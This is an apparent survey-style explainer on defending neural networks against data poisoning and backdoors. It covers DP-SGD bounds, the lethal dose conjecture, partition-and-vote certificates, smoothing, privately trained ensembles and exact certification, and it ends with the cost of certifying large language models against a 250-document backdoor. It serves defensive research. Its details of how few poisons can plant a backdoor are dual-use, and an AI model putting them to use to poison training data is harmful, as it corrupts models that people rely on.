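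The survey's 16 defenses didn't include DP-SGD, so the results aren't evidence that DP-SGD fails, but they are evidence of how much to expect from any defense that, like DP-SGD, has been tested mostly on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and short texts.

Whether a defense works can also depend on what the attacker controls. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors can survive in federated learning even when it combines differential privacy with other defenses. This contradicts the broader hope that adding differential privacy to a system makes backdoors fail, but not the theorem about k poisoned records, because the attackers control whole participants in the training, not just some records.

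### How few poisons can defeat any defense

The fourth step concerns limits that no training procedure can overcome. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 photographs covers 10,000 kinds of road sign, all equally common, and that nothing links one kind to another. Each kind appears about five times. If an attacker relabels all the photographs of one kind, no training method can recover the right label, however it treats the gradients, because the dataset no longer contains that information.

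Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a general rule behind such cases. Take one input, and let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can label it correctly with a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that no learner trained on N examples can tolerate more than about

$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisons, up to a constant factor. With more than that, an attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed, and who can both add and remove examples, can make the learner do no better than guessing. With the road signs, a learner needs about 10,000 photographs to have a good chance of seeing a particular kind at all, so N/n is about five.

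The rule applies to one input at a time, which matters because some inputs are harder to learn than others. Wang and colleagues point out that a handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8 or a 9. The rule also excludes learners that have the answers built in before training, because it requires a learner's answers to swap if someone swaps two labels throughout the data.

Wang and colleagues analyzed three kinds of task. The road signs are an example of the hardest kind, in which the learner has to memorize each input separately. In the easiest kind, the examples fall into perfectly separate groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. With ten equally large groups, n is around ten, and the attacker has to change about a tenth of the data. The limit for this easy task is therefore about a thousand times higher than for the road signs.

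In the third task, the examples of each class form a round, bell-shaped cloud. Let K be the number of classes, and let Δ be a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the input is almost as close to the center of another class as to its own. Wang and colleagues proved that a learner needs at least about K/Δ clean examples, and that an attacker needs at most about ΔN/K poisons. The two bounds multiply to N, as the conjecture predicts.

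The proof of this last case is incomplete, however. The conjecture requires the attacker to succeed with N/n poisons, so the proof would also have to show that some learner needs only about K/Δ examples, which a lower limit on n can't establish.

A simpler example shows that the gap matters. Suppose 51% of the people who label a certain picture call it a cat, 49% call it a dog, and the correct answer is the majority's. A learner needs about n = 4,100 labels to get this right 90% of the time. With N = 1,000,000 labels, N/n is about 240. But "cat" leads by 20,000 labels, so the attacker has to flip about 10,000 of them to produce a tie. A plain majority vote withstands about 40 times N/n poisoned labels, and this ratio grows without limit as the labels approach an even split. The conjecture can't hold for all tasks unless its constant depends on how clear-cut the labels are.

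Another of their theorems does not depend on a conjecture. Let d be the largest difference between two possible worlds in the probability of any event involving one example. An attacker who changes dN examples on average can make data from the first world look exactly like data from the second. If the right answer differs between the two worlds, every learner has to fail in one of them. This limits all defenses, including filters, but the limit is severe only when d is small.

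Differential privacy has the same kind of limit, because its guarantee applies equally to poisons and honest examples. For k honest examples to raise the probability of a right answer from 5% to 95%, the guarantee must allow a 19-fold increase, so (ignoring δ) kε must be at least ln 19, or about 2.9. To learn a new kind of sign from five photographs, a private model therefore needs an ε of at least 0.59. With that ε, the guarantee also allows five poisons to raise the probability of a wrong answer from 5% to 95%.

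### Does every defense cost accuracy?

Granziol makes a broader claim, that no defense can eliminate poisoning without making the model less able to fit complicated data. The proof covers one defense, which adds a penalty for steepness to the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big] + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|^2\big]$$

The gradient is again with respect to the input x, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. In kernel ridge regression, Granziol proved that raising κ always makes the model fit its training data less closely. The penalty also reduces the model's sensitivity in the directions where it is greatest, through which poisons tend to act.

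Granziol then tested the penalty on deep networks trained on small photographs, with 2% of the data poisoned. The networks also trained on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the photographs, and the penalty worked less well without these copies.

| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
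| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty nearly stopped the attack, but accuracy was almost six points lower than with the weakest penalty. Longer training recovered about four of those points but also brought back most of the backdoor. The result was almost the same as with the medium penalty and short training, which reached 79.2% accuracy and a 72.0% attack success rate. Granziol recommends longer training to get models that are both accurate and robust, but the table supports this only slightly. The clearest gain is about 1.4 points of accuracy at the same attack success rate, around 82%.

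These results fit the idea that a model able to learn a small pattern can also learn a small backdoor. They don't show that this holds for every defense, and earlier results are evidence against that broader claim. CutMix, for example, weakened a patch backdoor considerably and raised accuracy. A filter that removed exactly the poisoned examples wouldn't reduce accuracy either. A loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a defense can't tell poisons from rare honest examples and has to limit the influence of both.

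### Three different claims about proof

The evidence supports the claims "there is no proof that this works" and "nobody can prove that this works" to very different degrees, but people often infer the second from the first.

No known proof gives a useful limit on the effect of poisoning for clipping without noise, mixup, or training against simulated poisons. Researchers could still find one. The lack of a proof isn't evidence that these methods fail, and several of them did well in tests.

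DP-SGD, by contrast, has a correct proof, but at most of the settings that keep models accurate, its bound is above 100% for the number of poisons in the attack. A developer can make the bound meaningful by lowering ε or by reducing the number of records an attacker controls. A sharper theorem that used more than the value of ε might also help.

Guarantees against poisoning can be proved in some cases. Wang and colleagues' paper includes a theorem for a defense that trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) presents a framework for certifying the training process itself against poisoning. Proof is impossible only for particular combinations of task and attacker, such as learning a sign from five photographs when the attacker can relabel all five.

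## Training methods that do carry a certificate, and their price

A developer who wants a proof against more than a handful of poisons usually has to train many models and have them vote. For a given input, the margin of the vote gives a certified radius R, meaning that no attack with up to R poisons can change the answer. This method lowers accuracy, takes more computing time, or both. Two other approaches work out everything an attacker could do to a single training run, without a vote. One can give bounds too loose to use, and the other has so far worked only for tiny linear models.

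### Partition and vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided the training set into separate parts, trained one network on each, and had the networks vote on every input. An added example lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 50 networks vote on a picture of a road sign, with 31 votes for stop sign, 12 for speed limit and 7 for yield. The lead is 19 votes. An attacker who controls one network can move its vote from stop sign to speed limit, which reduces the lead by two. Nine poisons in nine different parts make the result 22 to 21, and stop sign still wins. A tenth would reverse it, so the certified radius is 9. With $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the general formula is

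$$R = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead counts as one vote smaller. The proof makes no assumption about what the poisons look like or how the networks learn. It treats the vote of any network whose part contains a poison as the attacker's to choose.

The proof requires that a poison affect only the part it enters. If the developer assigned examples to parts in rotation, one extra example at the start would shift all the others into different parts. Levine and Feizi instead assign each picture to a part using the sum of its own pixel values. They also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed, so that training on an unchanged part always produces the same network. An attacker can use the assignment rule to choose which part a poison enters, but the proof already allows for that.

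The radius R counts additions and removals. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition and can affect two parts, so a radius of 9 covers only four altered examples. The certificate also applies if the attack has already happened. If the developer's dataset contains nine added poisons, removing them gives the clean dataset, and training on that would have given the same answer.

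That answer may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose radius is at least the size of the attack. The median radius in the table below is the number of poisons at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. The training times are totals for one graphics processor.

| Dataset | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Training time |
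|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

This method works very well on handwritten digits. A network trained on only 20 digits is right about half the time, but a vote among 3,000 such networks is right 93% of the time. Photographs are much harder to learn from so few examples. Using more parts raises the largest possible radius, which is half the number of parts, but makes each network less accurate. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the median radius. With 1,000 parts the vote was right only 44.5% of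 the time, so there was no median radius. Ordinary networks in the tests described earlier reached 92% or more on CIFAR-10, so protection against nine poisons lowers accuracy by over 20 points.

Certified accuracy is pessimistic in that it lets the attacker choose a different set of poisons for each test input, whereas a real attacker has to use the same set for all of them.

The results improve a lot if the attacker can change labels but not pictures. Each network can then learn what pictures look like from the whole dataset, without labels, and use only the labels from its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version was 89.0% accurate and had a median radius of 392 flipped labels. When the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, Levine and Feizi certified every correctly classified picture, 95.5% of the total, against 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007. That is close to half,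 the point at which the labels would carry no information.

Later work made modest improvements to the vote. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) trained the networks on overlapping sets built from smaller pieces. This raised the certified share of test inputs by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. A simple vote also ignores the scores that each network gives to every class. *Run-off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses those scores in a second round between the two leading classes.

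Larger gains probably have to come from networks that need fewer examples. If the lethal dose conjecture of Wang and colleagues holds, partitioning turns the most data-efficient learner into one of the most robust defenses possible, up to a constant factor. (As the earlier example of the disputed cat picture showed, that constant can be large.)

Partitioning also helps explain why PATE without noise resisted backdoors best in the tests by Razmi and colleagues. The votes of its teacher models can have a certificate of this kind if the teachers' training is deterministic and each example is assigned to a part of the training data based only on the example itself.

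### Smoothing over training sets

In randomized smoothing, the developer makes many randomly altered copies of the training set, trains a model on each and outputs the most common prediction. If the random changes are large enough, a poisoned dataset produces nearly the same mixture of altered copies as a clean one, so the shares of the vote can't differ much. Levine and Feizi describe a version by Rosenfeld and colleagues that flips each label with a fixed probability. For linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues could calculate the vote directly instead of training all the models. Their median radius was 175 flipped labels on CIFAR-10 and below 200 on MNIST, where the model was less than 60% accurate. Adding noise to the pictures gave far weaker results, and the largest certificate that one such method reported was about two pixels, measured over all 13,007 pictures in the training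 set. Another version trains each model on a random subset of the data. Levine and Feizi note that its certificates hold only with high probability and that its median certificates were smaller than theirs on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Votes among privately trained models

DP-SGD already makes training random, so it can supply the votes without any change to the data. The developer trains many models on the same dataset, with fresh noise and batches each time, and outputs the class that most of them choose. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use differential privacy to certify individual predictions in this way.

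The vote can certify the prediction for a particular input, unlike the basic privacy bound. Poisoned examples may shift the class probabilities a little, but the vote stays the same as long as the leading class remains the most probable.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* gives the exact condition. Let $p_1$ be the probability that training on the developer's dataset produces a model that picks the leading class, and $p_2$ the same for the runner-up. Write $p_1'$ and $p_2'$ for the probabilities after an attack. The definition of differential privacy gives

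$$p_1' \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(p_1 - \delta)$$

The same reasoning applies to the event that a model does not pick the runner-up:

$$1 - p_2' \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - p_2 - \delta)$$

If the two right-hand sides add up to more than 1, then $p_1'$ must be larger than $p_2'$, and the leading class still wins. DP-SGD satisfies a whole curve of guarantees, with a smallest possible δ for every ε. The developer may use the most favorable point on that curve for each of the two inequalities. Writing δ(ε) for the curve, the prediction is safe if

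$$\max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) > 1$$

The curve depends on how the attacker splits R changes between $r_+$ additions and $r_-$ removals. There are R + 1 possible splits, and the method checks the condition for each one separately. Combining the curves into one worst-case curve first would be simpler but would give a weaker certificate.

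For each combination, the analysis depends on how many of the changed records land in a batch. Each record joins a batch with probability γ, the sampling rate. In the worst case, every removed record used to push the model one way with its full clipped gradient, and every added record pushes it the opposite way. Measured in units of the clipping norm, analyzing one training step then reduces to distinguishing between two random numbers, each with noise of standard deviation σ. The first is centered on the number of removed records that would have been in the batch, and the second on minus the number of added ones. A numerical procedure combines all the steps into one curve. The paper shows that no better certificate is possible for an analysis that uses only the vote shares and the rules of DP-SGD, and no information about the network.

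### How many poisons the vote can withstand

In the experiments, a network pretrained on ImageNet was retrained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, mainly for 8 epochs, with σ = 3, a clipping norm of 1 and batches of 128. When σ is this large compared with the sampling rate, each step behaves almost like one without random batches and with noise of σ/γ, so the radius can be estimated by hand.

On CIFAR-10, γ is 128/50,000 = 0.00256, and 8 epochs take 3,125 steps. The strength of one record is therefore

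$$\mu = \frac{\gamma\sqrt{T}}{\sigma} = \frac{0.00256 \times 55.9}{3} \approx 0.048$$

which is the same as the push-to-noise ratio for one poison. R records have a combined strength of Rμ. If the leading class wins a share p of the training runs, the vote is safe as long as

$$R < \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\mu}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 95% it is 1.645, so the prediction is safe against about 34 additions and removals (1.645/0.048), or against 17 replacements.

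Using the whole curve covers more records than using a single pair of ε and δ. At the usual δ of 0.00001, these settings give an ε of about 0.15, and group privacy with that pair alone would cover only about 15 records.

The next table compares this radius with the one from partitioning into 100 parts, for a vote between two classes in which ties go to the leader.

| Share of votes for the leading class | Radius with 100 parts | Radius with DP-SGD (σ = 3, 8 epochs) |
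|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 5 |
| 75% | 25 | 14 |
| 95% | 45 | 34 |
| 99% | 49 | 48 |
| 99.9% | 50 at most | 64 |

At the same share of the vote, partitioning usually gives the larger radius. But the practical result depends on whether networks each trained on 500 clean pictures agree with one another more often than networks trained on all 50,000 with heavy noise. The paper plots certified accuracy for both methods, using 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 on MNIST, but doesn't give the numerical values. It reports that its analysis improves on the earlier certificate for DP-SGD.

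The developer also has to estimate the share of the vote from a limited number of models. Even if every model agrees, the developer needs 135 of them to establish a share of at least 95% with 99.9% confidence. With 100 unanimous models the radius would be about 31, and with 1,000 it would be about 51. Each model requires a full private training run, and every prediction requires an answer from all the models. The paper acknowledges that this takes a lot of computation but notes that developers can train the models in parallel and certify offline.

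Training more models can't raise the radius to 250, the number of poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. At σ = 3, the vote would have to be so close to unanimous that confirming it would require more than $10^{32}$ models. To cover 250 records with a 95% vote, the developer would need about seven times as much noise, or about 50 times as much data with the same batch size and number of epochs. Training for 15 epochs instead of 8 would reduce the coverage of a 95% vote to about 25 records.

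### A mistake in the earlier certificate

Liu, Cullen and colleagues reported that their method certified predictions against more than twice as many poisons as earlier methods on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* found an error in the theorem behind these results. Several records in the same batch can change the sum of the gradients by several times the clipping norm. The theorem in effect treated a group of r records as a single record that appears in more batches, so it assumed that the group could change the sum by no more than one record could.

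The mistake hardly matters with few poisons and small batches, because two poisons rarely share a batch. In the CIFAR-10 example at σ = 3, the mistaken formula would give a radius of about 36 instead of 34. The error grows with the noise, because stronger noise lets the certificate cover larger groups. With enough noise to cover 250 records, the mistaken formula would give a radius of about 400. At σ = 34 or more, it would certify a 95% vote against any number of poisons, even replacement of the entire dataset. These figures are estimates from the Gaussian approximation and do not measure the error in the published radii. But the claimed twofold improvement is unproven until someone recalculates it.

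The paper also gives a corrected version of the old theorem, but this version is far too conservative because it assumes that a batch containing any of the r records contains all of them. In the same example, it would cover no more than about five records. The newer analysis avoids both problems by counting how many of the records are in each batch.

### Backdoors that need a trigger

A certificate for a clean picture of a stop sign doesn't cover the same sign with a sticker on it, because the sticker makes it a different input. To cover a backdoor, the proof has to allow for changes to the training data and to the input at the same time. The primal-dual method is mainly meant to provide such a proof.

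The developer adds random noise to each input before classifying it, which limits how much a small trigger can change the vote. The method then combines this limit with the one for training. With partitioning, the combination has a simple form. If the attacker makes R changes to data divided into M parts, and the noise on the input has the curve $\delta_b(\varepsilon)$, the combined curve is

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{M} + \Big(1 - \frac{R}{M}\Big)\,\delta_b(\varepsilon)$$

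With 100 parts and 10 changes, for example, the attacker controls a tenth of the votes outright and can change the others only through the trigger.

The certificate covers only small triggers. One test on MNIST allowed a change to the input with a total length of 0.2, which is less than changing a single pixel from black to white and many times smaller than a visible patch.

### Bounding every possible training run

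*Abstract Gradient Training* needs only one model and leaves the training procedure unchanged. It calculates a range for every parameter that includes any value an allowed attack could produce.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. A batch contains ten examples, each with a gradient of 0.5, and the attacker can replace one of them. If gradients always lie between −1 and 1, the batch's average gradient can be anything from 0.35 to 0.55, so the parameter lies between 0.945 and 0.965 after the step. The gradients in the next step depend on the parameter's value, so the calculation has to cover every value in this range as well as the attacker's next replacement. At the end of training, the developer can certify the model's answer for a particular input if every parameter value in the final range gives that answer.

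The attacker in this analysis may replace examples with arbitrary ones, or may make only small changes to a given number of examples. The same ranges can show what would happen if the developer deleted some of the data, for instance at a person's request.

The method is sound, meaning it never certifies a prediction that an attack could change. But it is incomplete, so it may fail to certify a prediction that is safe. A separate range for each parameter includes many combinations that no attack could produce, and the excess accumulates with each training step. *Abstract Gradient Training* can narrow the ranges by solving an optimization problem at each step, which takes more computation.

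The certificate also applies to only one training run, with fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of examples. A developer who retrains with a different random seed has to calculate it again. The certificate for a vote among DP-SGD models does not have this restriction, because it already accounts for the randomness of training.

### Exact certification

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the excess, but only for very small problems. It expresses the attack, every step of training and the final test as one large optimization problem. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes that example and 0 if not, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the number of poisons allowed. Further equations describe how the gradients depend on the data and how the parameters depend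 on the gradients.

A solver then searches for stronger attacks while lowering a limit that no attack can exceed. When the strongest attack it has found reaches that limit, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

Every model had a single linear layer. The three datasets had 80, 100 and 320 training examples, and the largest had ten features per example. Sosnin and colleagues gave the solver an hour and eight processor threads for each problem. On a two-class task with 100 points, the solver found the exact worst case only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and more than a billion ways to choose six.

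Incomplete methods, including *Abstract Gradient Training*, certified none of the test accuracy in any of these experiments. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those in earlier work, so that one changed example makes up more of each batch. The exact method provided useful certificates on the same problems, so the zero came from loose bounds rather than from attacks that could reduce accuracy to zero. This answers a small part of the question Goldblum and colleagues raised about whether attacks are too weak or bounds too pessimistic, but the result does not cover larger networks or differential privacy.

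### What each certificate costs

| Method | Main assumptions | Radius | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioning, MNIST, 1,200 parts | Deterministic training | 448 for the median test picture | 95.9% | 1,200 small training runs, 6.6 hours |
| Partitioning, CIFAR-10, 50 parts | Deterministic training | 9 for the median test picture | 70.2% | 50 small training runs, 1.2 hours |
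| Label-only partitioning, CIFAR-10, 1,000 parts | The attacker changes only labels | 392 for the median test picture | 89.0% | 5.5 hours, plus learning from the unlabeled pictures |
| Smoothing over labels, CIFAR-10 | The attacker changes only labels, and the classifier is linear | 175 for the median test picture | Below 60% on MNIST | Direct calculation, without training many models |
| Votes among DP-SGD models, CIFAR-10 | Per-example clipping, noise and random batches | About 34 for a 95% vote (estimate) | Falls as the noise increases | At least 135 full training runs |
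| *Abstract Gradient Training* | Fixed seed and order of examples | Depends on the problem, and can be zero | Same as ordinary training | One training run, with a range for every parameter |
| Exact certification | Fixed seed and order, and a linear model | Exact worst case for up to 5 flipped labels out of 100 | Same as ordinary training | Up to an hour per problem |

Partitioning works with any kind of data and any classifier, provided that training is deterministic. The number of parts must suit the dataset, since 1,200 parts work well for digits but would severely reduce a photograph classifier's accuracy. The developer can choose the number by measuring accuracy and vote margins, without knowing anything about the attack.

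Voting among DP-SGD models is nearly as general, but the network has to learn by gradient descent, and the developer has to freeze or replace any batch normalization layers. As in the tests by Razmi and colleagues, the guarantee doesn't cover the ImageNet pictures.

Label-only methods aren't attack-agnostic, because they assume the attacker doesn't change the inputs. *Abstract Gradient Training* applies in principle to many networks and datasets, but someone has to derive valid ranges for each operation in the network. Exact certification can in principle handle deeper networks, but the solver already reaches its limit on linear ones.

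None of these methods is practical yet for a large language model. To certify against 250 added documents by partitioning the data, a developer would need at least 500 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the data, and their vote would have to be unanimous. Certifying a vote among DP-SGD models would require more than a hundred full training runs. Voting also works best when the output is a label, because two models rarely produce the same paragraph, even when the meaning is the same.
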